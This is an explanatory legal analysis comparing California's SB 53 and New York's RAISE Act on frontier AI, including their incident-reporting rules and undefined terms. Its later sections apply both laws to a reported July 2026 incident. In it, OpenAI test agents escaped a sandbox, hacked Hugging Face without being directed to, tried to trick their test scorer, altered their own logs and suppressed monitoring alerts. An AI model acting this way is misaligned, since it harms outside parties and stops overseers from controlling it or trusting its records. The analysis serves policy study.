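# How California and New York could enforce their frontier AI laws against the same developer

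## What each law requires and where the wording differs

California and New York have each passed a law on the safety of frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems whose training takes the most computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, then signed a heavily revised version on 27 March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. From that day, the same few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, will have similar duties in both states. A comparable Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the beginning of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y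 Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

The California and New York laws both work mainly through disclosure, and neither makes a developer prove that a model is safe before releasing it. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and it must follow that framework. It must also describe each new model on release, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report serious incidents.

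The usual consequence of failing in one of these duties is a civil penalty, which is money that a court orders the developer to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. To get one, the state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, has to bring a civil action, a lawsuit in the state's name asking a court to find that the developer broke the law. New York's act also provides for rulemaking, in which a government agency writes binding regulations under a power given to it by the legislature.

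### Which developers fall under both laws

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue, and the thresholds are the same in both states. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote New York's law in March 2026, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun training one and intends to use that much computing power, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that a business that only buys an AI product is neither.

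A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the clauses that let an attorney general sue for penalties, section 22757.15 in California and section 1427 in New York, apply only to large frontier developers. If a smaller company trained a model above the compute threshold and then hid a critical safety incident, it would be breaking both laws, but neither attorney general could collect a penalty under them.

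Section 1425 limits New York's act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". This limit is loose because any one of the three activities is enough, even if it happens only partly in the state. The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, though providing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company that trains a model in California, runs it on servers in Texas and sells access over the internet has, on any natural reading, deployed it partly in New York once customers in Buffalo can use it.

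The limit is looser still because it applies to the model. Once the act covers a model, the developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to" it. The clause does not require that the harm happen in New York or that the New York version of the product cause it. Based on the text alone, both states' laws cover an accident in a San Francisco laboratory involving a model that New Yorkers also use.

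SB 53 has no territorial clause. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck observes that California did not expressly restrict the law to developers based there and that Newsom presented it as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. The missing clause makes no practical difference for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are headquartered in San Francisco, but it could matter for a developer with its staff and servers elsewhere. California's attorney general would then have to rely on the absence of any limit and on a closing provision that requires courts to construe the act liberally. New York's law has no such provision, but section 1425 makes one largely unnecessary for this purpose.

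A large frontier developer that offers its model to the American public falls under both laws, and the exceptions are narrow. New York exempts academic research by its accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a research consortium in the state. California exempts neither, but SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. New York's RAISE Act has no such clause, so a developer with a defence contract, for example, would have to rely on federal law itself to challenge the state's requirements.

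### How New York's text came to follow California's

In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill to prevent catastrophic harm from frontier models. Newsom then convened a working group of experts to craft a policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). California's SB 53, which followed, relies heavily on transparency.

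New York's requirements ended up nearly the same as California's after late amendments. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed on the understanding that the legislature would pass amendments bringing the act closer to SB 53. The legislature did so with S. 8828, which repealed and replaced the whole article.

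The December text instead covered developers based on their spending on computing, with a threshold of $100 million, and addressed "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It required a "safety and security protocol" in place of a frontier AI framework. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the two as overlapping but not identical. Developers would have sent incident reports directly to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to a summary on JD Supra. PYMNTS noted at the time that the December text also prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

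New York's March text dropped the December text's ban on releasing a model that was too dangerous, so the state's attorney general can't argue that a release was unlawful for that reason alone. She has to show that the developer skipped tests or safeguards its framework promised before release, or that it described the risk falsely. California's attorney general is in the same position.

The two laws' definitions are now almost identical. SB 53's main chapter defines twelve terms: affiliate, artificial intelligence model, catastrophic risk, critical safety incident, deploy, foundation model, frontier AI framework, frontier developer, frontier model, large frontier developer, model weight and property. New York's section 1420 defines all twelve in the same words, apart from numerals, punctuation and cross-references. Under a separate clause in both laws, a fall in the value of a company's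 shares does not count as damage to property. New York adds four definitions. Three only identify the department, its superintendent and the office that administers the act. The fourth defines "person" as more or less any private individual, business or group.

The New York act contains a cross-reference error, presumably left over from copying California's law. Section 1422 exempts internal-use risk summaries from public records requests and cites section 1421 for the duty to file them, but that duty is in section 1422 itself. In California's law, the duty is in the earlier of the two corresponding sections.

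Because the two laws share definitions, if the attorneys general disagree about whether an event was a "critical safety incident", neither can point to a difference in statutory wording. They could still interpret the definitions differently, because the laws leave several of the words in them undefined.

### The duties side by side

The table compares the two laws as the California Legislature and the New York State Senate wrote them. "DFS office" means the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in New York's Department of Financial Services, which administers the RAISE Act. "Cal OES" means California's Office of Emergency Services.

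| Matter | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Territory | No clause | Models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Frontier AI framework | Describes how the large developer "approaches" ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the large developer "handles" the same ten matters |
| Changes to the framework | Yearly review; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Same |
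| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | Publish before or at deployment; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Same |
| False or misleading statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about compliance with the framework; exception for reasonable statements in good faith | Same |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | To Cal OES every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the large developer specifies | To the DFS office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule to which the office agrees |
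| Critical safety incident | Report to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it | Report to the DFS office within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Passing reports on | Attorney general or Cal OES may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies" | DFS office may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and must consider sending them to the attorney general |
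| Registration and fees | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years; large developers share the cost of running the act |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; internal channel for anonymous reports at large developers | No provision |
| Harm caused by others | No provision | Large developer may argue that someone or something else was responsible |
| Regulations | Cal OES may accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | Same power, plus a general power to make rules under section 1429 |
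| Penalty in the attorney general's civil action | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for each later one |
| Penalty without a lawsuit | None | $1,000 a day for registration failures, after notice and a hearing |

Most of the publishing duties are identical, and one set of web pages can satisfy them in both states. Under both laws, the transparency report can be part of a longer document, such as the system card that developers publish with a new model. Both allow the same redactions, for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, and require the developer to keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers must file separately in each state, because each has its own office, deadlines and rule on who sets the schedule.

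The laws differ on how much control a developer has over when it files internal-use summaries. These summaries cover the risk from models the developer runs for its own purposes, including the risk that a model gets around the people supervising it. California lets the developer choose a schedule other than quarterly if the schedule is reasonable and the developer puts it in writing, but in New York the developer may only request a different schedule. National Law Review reports that the DFS office's guidance already sets a default, which is to file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter.

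### "Approaches" and "handles"

The duty to publish and follow a framework matters most, because each law penalises a large developer both for failing to publish a compliant framework and for failing to follow the one it has published. Both laws require the framework to cover the same ten matters, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the developer's response to critical safety incidents.

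The two laws use different verbs. California requires a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" these matters, and Public.Law's copy of the codified law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, has the same wording. New York requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them.

Lawyers have mostly treated this difference as unimportant. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the frameworks the two laws require identical. Gluck thinks the change of verb may not matter, though she allows that "handles" could signal a slightly greater expectation of working practice over general description. However, her version of the New York sentence omits the words "in detail", which seem more important than the verb. An attorney general would struggle to persuade a court that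 a company had described its "approach" to third-party testing but not its "handling" of it, and could much more easily argue that a single vague paragraph on the subject lacks detail.

Suppose a framework says only that the company "works with external experts where appropriate." That is arguably a description of an approach, but it is hard to call it a detailed one. The same document could therefore comply with California's law but violate New York's, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

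A California court might well demand a fair amount of detail even without New York's wording. SB 53 also requires developers to "implement" and "comply with" their frameworks, so a framework plainly has to be something a company can act on. The instruction to read the act liberally would also help an attorney general who found a framework empty. But California's attorney general would have to argue for a requirement that New York's can base directly on the text.

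California can also enforce any specific commitment that a company writes to satisfy New York, because the commitment becomes part of the company's published framework and SB 53 requires the company to follow that framework. If the company promises New York two rounds of outside testing and carries out only one, California can also sue over the missing round.

### Two clocks for the same incident

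Both laws recognise the same four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model that results in death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

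California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. New York gives 72 hours, starting either when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. The second trigger prevents a developer from postponing the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

Suppose a developer's engineers open a set of logs at 9 a.m. on a Monday and find good reason to believe that a model has been deceiving them in the way the definition describes. The developer must report to New York's DFS office by 9 a.m. on Thursday, even if questions remain. If reading the logs also counts as discovery in California, the developer has until Tuesday of the week after next to report to Cal OES, and it has longer if discovery means confirming the incident. The DFS office will normally receive its report first, about twelve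 days sooner when both periods start together.

Both states require the same four things in a report: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could therefore send California a copy of its New York report. It could also send California a different account written twelve days later, leaving the two states with different versions of the same event. Both states let the developer file an amended report when it learns more. New York's office may share its copy with "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include another state's attorney general. California's list of recipients ends with "appropriate state agencies", and it is less clear whether that includes other states' agencies.

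Both laws have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must disclose the incident within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The authority need not be Cal OES or the DFS office, so one call to the right agency might satisfy the rule in both states. But the 24-hour notice does not replace the 72-hour report to New York, according to Infobae, which draws on the DFS office's guidance.

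Each state may also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, if the responsible office designates one. New York, unlike California, requires the developer to send the DFS office a copy of any federal report at the same time as it files the original with the federal government.

### Provisions that only one state has

New York's largest addition is registration. Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file with the DFS office and has paid its share of the cost of administering the act. The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three contacts for officials. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns five percent or more of it, and everyone who did in the preceding five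 years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is fifty percent. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The DFS office publishes a list of the developers that have filed and divides the cost among them.

Registration opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae, after WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reported in September that it would open that month. The department wants large developers to register by 1 January 2027, the day section 1428 takes effect according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register. Under the statute, the DFS office can, after notice and a hearing, impose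 $1,000 for each day without a filing or each day that false information stands uncorrected, and can charge the company any fees it owes. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The ban on operating without a current statement is a more serious consequence, although the act does not provide for an injunction to enforce it.

California adds protection for whistleblowers, which the legislature placed in the Labor Code. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer of any size may not stop such an employee from reporting, or retaliate for a report, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report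 to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate the problem. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter.

These rights come with enforcement tools that the rest of the act lacks. An employee can sue the company herself and recover attorney's fees if she wins. Once she shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

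California defines "critical safety incident" more broadly in this chapter than in its reporting rules. The broader definition covers foundation models of any size and includes tampering with a model's weights that damages property without hurting anyone. An employee may therefore be responsible for managing a kind of incident that her employer has no duty to report to Cal OES. The chapter also gives California's attorney general a source of information inside the companies, and the RAISE Act has no equivalent provision. The chapter names "the Attorney General" as a recipient, which in a California statute means California's attorney general. An employee who preferred to write to New York would need protection from another law, such as California's general whistleblower statute, which the chapter leaves intact.

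Section 1427 of New York's act provides that nothing in the act prevents a large frontier developer from arguing that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. If a terrorist group used a model to help make a weapon, the developer could argue that the group was responsible. The clause preserves this argument but does not grant immunity, and the argument is of limited use against the violations that the act penalises. A developer that failed to report an incident on time, for example, would still be in violation whoever caused the harm. The clause might help reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation. Nothing in SB 53 forbids a developer to make the same argument in California.

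### Who may sue, and for how much

Only the attorney general can sue for the statutory penalties in either state. SB 53 provides for a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General". The RAISE Act gives this power to New York's attorney general and expressly creates no private right of action, so someone harmed cannot sue a developer merely for violating the act.

Both laws penalize a developer on the same four grounds: failing to publish or transmit a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to comply with its own framework. Under both, the amount depends on the violation's severity. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, the figure in the codified clause reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* (2026). New York's maximum is also $1 million for a first violation but rises to $3 million for each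 later one. Neither law specifies how to count violations, which matters much more than the maximums when a failure lasts for months.

Commentary from around the turn of 2026 may not match the final New York text. Gluck's comparison, which uses the Assembly's bill, A 9449, lists injunctive relief (a court order to do or stop doing something) and declaratory relief (a formal ruling on what the law requires) among the attorney general's remedies. Section 1427 in S. 8828 provides only for monetary remedies, as does California's penalty clause. Both acts add to duties under other law and do not limit existing remedies, so either attorney general can still use their state's general statutes alongside the new one.

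In New York, enforcement is now split between the DFS office, which takes registrations and reports and can impose the daily penalty, and the attorney general, who decides whether to sue over other violations. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, a week after the portal opened, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Much of what she learns will depend on the DFS office, because the act only requires it to consider sending her the reports it receives.

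## Terms neither law defines, tested on one incident

The definitions that California and New York share do not cover many of the terms that determine a developer's duties. For example, both laws define catastrophic risk with numbers, but neither gives a baseline for deciding whether that risk has "materially increased". The table lists nine undefined terms that appear in both laws.

| Undefined term | What depends on it |
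|---|---|
| "loss of control" | Whether an injury involving a model is a critical safety incident |
| "deceptive techniques" | Whether a model's conduct towards its developer can be reportable when nobody is hurt |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Whether such deception is serious enough to report |
| "substantially modified" | Whether the release of a changed model requires a new transparency report |
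| "material modification" | Whether the developer must publish a changed framework, with reasons, within 30 days |
| "extensively internally" | Which decisions to use a model inside the company the framework has to cover |
| "industry consensus best practices" | Which outside practices the framework has to address |
| "compliant document" | Whether a published framework or report is poor enough to justify a penalty |
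| "severity" | How large the penalty is, up to the maximum |

Courts normally give an undefined word its ordinary meaning in context. For several of these terms, the context supports more than one meaning.

### Terms that decide whether an incident is reportable

"Loss of control" could mean that the developer can no longer stop or direct a model, or only that the model acted outside its instructions for a while. The wording gives some support to the first, stricter meaning, because the definition of catastrophic risk uses a different phrase, "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and courts usually presume that a legislature uses different words to mean different things. A model might evade control for ten minutes without its developer having lost control of it. But the looser meaning would not lead to many trivial reports in either state, because a loss of control is reportable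 only if it causes death or bodily injury.

Litigants already use "loss of control" loosely. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, four organisations suing five AI companies apply the phrase to events in which models "acted without human intervention", whether or not anyone was injured. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If those were OpenAI's words and not the state's paraphrase, an attorney general could quote them against the company to argue for the looser meaning.

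Suppose a test agent disrupts a hospital's computers and a patient is injured, but engineers shut the agent down within minutes. A developer using the strict meaning would say it never lost control and would not report the incident under this heading, but the loose meaning would require a report.

"Deceptive techniques" is harder to interpret. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an article for the Institute for Law & AI, point out that deception is difficult to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intends. A developer could argue that it does depend on intent, because the model must use the techniques "against the frontier developer" and "to subvert" its controls or monitoring, and both phrases suggest a purpose. On that reading, the developer would report only when it had evidence of such a purpose, perhaps from the reasoning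 many models write out as they work.

An attorney general could reply that a technique is a method, and that falsifying a log is a deceptive method regardless of what happened inside the model. Both laws define an AI model as a system that can have "explicit or implicit objectives", so a court could attribute a purpose to a model without deciding whether it has a mind. A developer that accepted this argument would have to treat every falsified log or disguised message as a possible critical safety incident, and then check whether the remaining conditions were met.

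One of those conditions is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The phrase could refer to risk that the incident created. A developer would then report only if the deception had made an event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, noticeably more likely. The repeated materiality requirement supports this reading, since a risk must be "foreseeable and material" to count as catastrophic and must also have materially increased.

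The verb "demonstrates" favours a wider meaning. An incident can demonstrate a risk without adding to it, just as a near miss between two aircraft can reveal a fault in air traffic control. A California Assembly committee analysis described the purpose of incident reporting as tracking "severe or high-risk events", which implies that some reportable events are high-risk but not severe. Under the wider meaning, a developer would compare each incident with its latest risk assessment and report any that showed the assessment had understated the risk. That assessment would be a sensible baseline, but neither law specifies whether to use it or an alternative, such as the risk from the developer's previous model.

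### Terms that decide what a developer must publish and what it pays

"Substantially modified" matters whenever a developer updates a released model, whether it trains the model further or only gives it new tools or weaker filters. The definition of a frontier model mentions "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and both named examples change the model itself. A developer following that list would publish a new transparency report only after more training. But the report must also describe restrictions on the model's use and, for a large developer, the steps taken under its framework. Weaker filters could make both descriptions wrong. By that reasoning, the developer would need a new report whenever it changed tools or safeguards enough to alter what people could do with the model.

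The developer sets the first test for substantial modification, because its framework must explain how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". An attorney general would probably start with that test and turn to the statute if the test was implausible or the developer had ignored it.

Developers have no such role in defining "material modification", which concerns changes to the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report published with the model. If this clarification changed what the framework required, it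 was arguably a material modification, which OpenAI had to publish in the framework itself with a justification. If it only explained the existing requirements, OpenAI had no such duty. The two attorneys general could disagree about this too, and each would have to interpret OpenAI's ambiguous wording as well as their own state's law.

A framework must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally". A company might apply this only to its staff's everyday work, not to testing. A state could argue that a test involving a thousand agents is extensive by any ordinary measure, and that the drafters wanted safeguards reviewed before a company took that kind of risk.

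A "compliant document" could be one that covers every listed topic, however badly. An earlier California Assembly analysis, written when the bill's death threshold was still 100, supports this reading. According to the analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company could then satisfy the topic of "industry consensus best practices" by explaining how it considered them, even if it adopted few. It would also be well placed to dispute which practices had consensus behind them, because the industry has only a handful of large developers.

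The enacted definition suggests a more demanding standard. It describes a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a developer would have to describe procedures its staff could carry out, not just state good intentions. California's law also encourages, but does not require, developers to make the disclosures in their transparency reports consistent with "industry best practices". That sentence gives developers their clearest argument that a report can fall short of best practices without violating the law. New York omitted it, so developers there can't rely on that argument, although the omission does not create a duty to follow best practices.

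"Severity" affects only the size of the penalty, but it could make the difference between a token sum and the maximum. A developer would want a court to measure severity by the resulting harm, so it could argue that a late report about an incident in which nobody was hurt deserves a very small penalty. But the statutes refer to the severity "of the violation", and most violations concern documents and reports and rarely injure anyone directly. It therefore makes more sense to consider how important the missing information was, how long the company withheld it and whether it did so deliberately. To prepare for that approach, a developer would record what it knew at each point and why it decided not to report.

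### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. Agents, meaning models that carry out a series of actions on their own, escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told them to hack as part of the test but had not told them to attack another company.

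*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the main dates from OpenAI's investigation. The activity that led to the breach began in May. The core of the attack started on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it on 17 July, though only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it announced this the next day.

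OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The organisations found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents were trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained improperly. They also altered logs of their own actions.

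SB 53 was in force throughout, but the RAISE Act had not yet taken effect, so OpenAI had no duty to report anything to New York. The New York analysis below is hypothetical and assumes the act already applied.

### Injury and harm on a catastrophic scale

The two kinds of critical safety incident that require death or bodily injury are interference with a model's weights and loss of control. Both are easy to rule out because Arnold and Llerena found no physical injury in the incident, and none of the later accounts describes one. OpenAI's agents ran loose for days without the company noticing, which would satisfy the broad meaning of "loss of control" and perhaps the strict one, but without an injury the incident qualifies under neither.

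The agents' conduct closely matched part of the definition of catastrophic risk. They carried out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the list of conduct that can create such a risk. An attorney general could try to argue that the risk materialised once the agents did these things, and that any harm to Hugging Face therefore counts as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

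This argument is weak because both laws define the risk by the scale of the harm, and no harm on that scale has occurred. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited and conclude that the incident is not one of the three kinds that require actual harm.

### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

The remaining clause, on deception, is the only one that requires no harm. It applies only if the agents deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

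In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. One plausible explanation was that the agents had used every available means to solve their task. METR and Redwood's findings in August made that explanation much less convincing. According to Forlini, the agents ran a large project to tamper with their logs and changed transcripts of their earlier activity, and one agent often coordinated this work.

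OpenAI could still argue that the agents' target was the scorer, a program that graded a test, and that they fooled it to get a good grade. On this account, fooling the scorer was cheating but not deception "against the frontier developer". But a company running more than a thousand agents can't have a person watch each one. It supervises them through software and relies partly on logs to find out what they did. If agents falsify the logs, they mislead anyone at the company who later reads them, even if the agents' immediate aim was to mislead a program.

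This answer seems better, at least for the altered logs. It is less certain that the scorer itself was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", because a scorer measures what a model can do and doesn't necessarily restrain it. A state would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI's safety staff used the same logs and that the changes delayed their work. The published findings, as Forlini reports them, connect the tampering to the scorer and attribute OpenAI's late discovery to inadequate monitoring.

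SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to produce "this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably falls outside this exclusion for that reason, since nothing they had seen suggested that the designers had contemplated an attack on a real company.

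OpenAI could argue that the evaluation elicited this general type of behaviour and that the agents merely took it too far. Hacking consists largely of getting around controls, often by deception, and the company had removed the filters so that its models would do it. But the same argument would exempt deception in almost any test of hacking ability, including deception that the developer never expected and would most need to know about. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to spare developers from reporting deception that a test was designed to elicit.

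Both laws can still apply to the incident even though the models were being tested and one was unreleased. In both states, a report must indicate whether the incident "was associated with internal use of a frontier model", which would be unnecessary if the laws covered only released models. The laws may not cover a model early in its training, because it may not yet have passed the computing threshold for a frontier model.

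Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They argue that a break-in with limited losses falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage, and that most improvements in AI capabilities increase potential harm to some extent. If every such improvement counted, the word "materially" would exclude very little.

On the other side, the incident revealed failures of control as well as an improvement in hacking ability. The agents escaped an environment built to contain them, about 700 of them took part in an attack that nobody had ordered, and OpenAI did not know that they had breached Hugging Face until a week later. If the target had been a hospital or a power company, the same failure of monitoring could have done far more damage. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*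 (2026) reports that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A warning shot injures nobody but shows that something worse is possible, which is close to what "demonstrates" means here.

### How two offices could reach opposite answers

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not explain which condition of the deception clause was missing. Snow's answer also became harder to defend sixteen days later, when METR and Redwood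 published their findings on the altered logs.

If the RAISE Act had been in force and New York's DFS office had considered the same question in September, its staff could have reasoned that the altered logs were a deceptive technique, that logs are a form of monitoring, that the evaluation was designed to elicit hacking and not deception, and that a week of undetected activity by hundreds of agents demonstrated a materially higher risk than OpenAI had previously recognised. The text supports each step. Cal OES could apply the same four conditions and conclude that the agents had deceived a grading program, in a test where circumventing controls was expected, with consequences far below the catastrophic scale. OpenAI would then have had to report the incident in New York but not in California, even though the two laws' definitions match word for word.

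The two offices could disagree without either having been careless. Three of the four conditions require a judgement about the model or about future danger, and the states could reach different conclusions on any one of them. The offices might also have different information. Arnold and Llerena criticise the laws for making the duty to report an incident depend on facts, such as whether a model was being deceptive, that investigators may learn only after someone has reported it.

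The laws' legislative findings also differ slightly, and an office could cite them to support its conclusion. California's findings link catastrophic risks to malicious use and to "malfunctions, including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking". New York's corresponding finding mentions catastrophic risks but not hacking. On this point, California's text supports reporting somewhat more than New York's does, although Cal OES is the office that has declined to require it.

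Other reactions don't settle whether SB 53 covered the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Politico's report that the incident fell outside the existing disclosure rules. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The request suggests that OpenAI thought the law did not already cover the incident, but the company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, because it might have missed a deadline if the law did apply.

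California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident in November under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes his complaint as describing models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This wording is close to that of the deception clause and is in tension with Cal OES's position. The complaint also mentions OpenAI's October disclosure that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, and the two offices would have fewer reasons to disagree. They would still have to decide whether suppressing an alert is deception and how much risk it revealed.

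### When the reports would have been due

If the incident was reportable in both states, the most natural starting point for both deadlines is Monday 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were behind the attack. That evidence supported at least a reasonable belief about who was responsible, which would start New York's 72 hours. The report would have been due at the same hour on Thursday 23 July. If finding the evidence also counted as "discovering" the incident, California's 15 days would have ended on Tuesday 4 August.

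OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July came before both deadlines, but it would not have satisfied either law by itself. Both laws require the developer to send the responsible office a report explaining why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A company that believed the event did not qualify would have no such explanation to give.

The starting date is open to dispute too. New York could argue for 19 July, the date of the alert, though an alert about unusual activity may not have told OpenAI enough. OpenAI could argue that on 20 July it knew about a break-in but not about any deception, and that a break-in without injury or catastrophic harm is not a critical safety incident. The starting date would then be the day OpenAI learned of the altered logs. Forlini's account doesn't give that date, but it can't have been later than 26 August, when METR and Redwood published their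 findings.

| Possible starting point | New York, 72 hours (hypothetical) | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July: monitoring alert | 22 July | 3 August |
| 20 July: evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | 23 July | 4 August |
| 26 August at the latest: knowledge of the altered logs | 29 August | 10 September |

The choice of starting point could therefore move each deadline by more than five weeks, while the two states' deadlines differ by only twelve days. New York's "reasonable belief" trigger makes delay harder to justify. In California, a company could more easily say that it hadn't discovered the incident until it understood what the agents had done.

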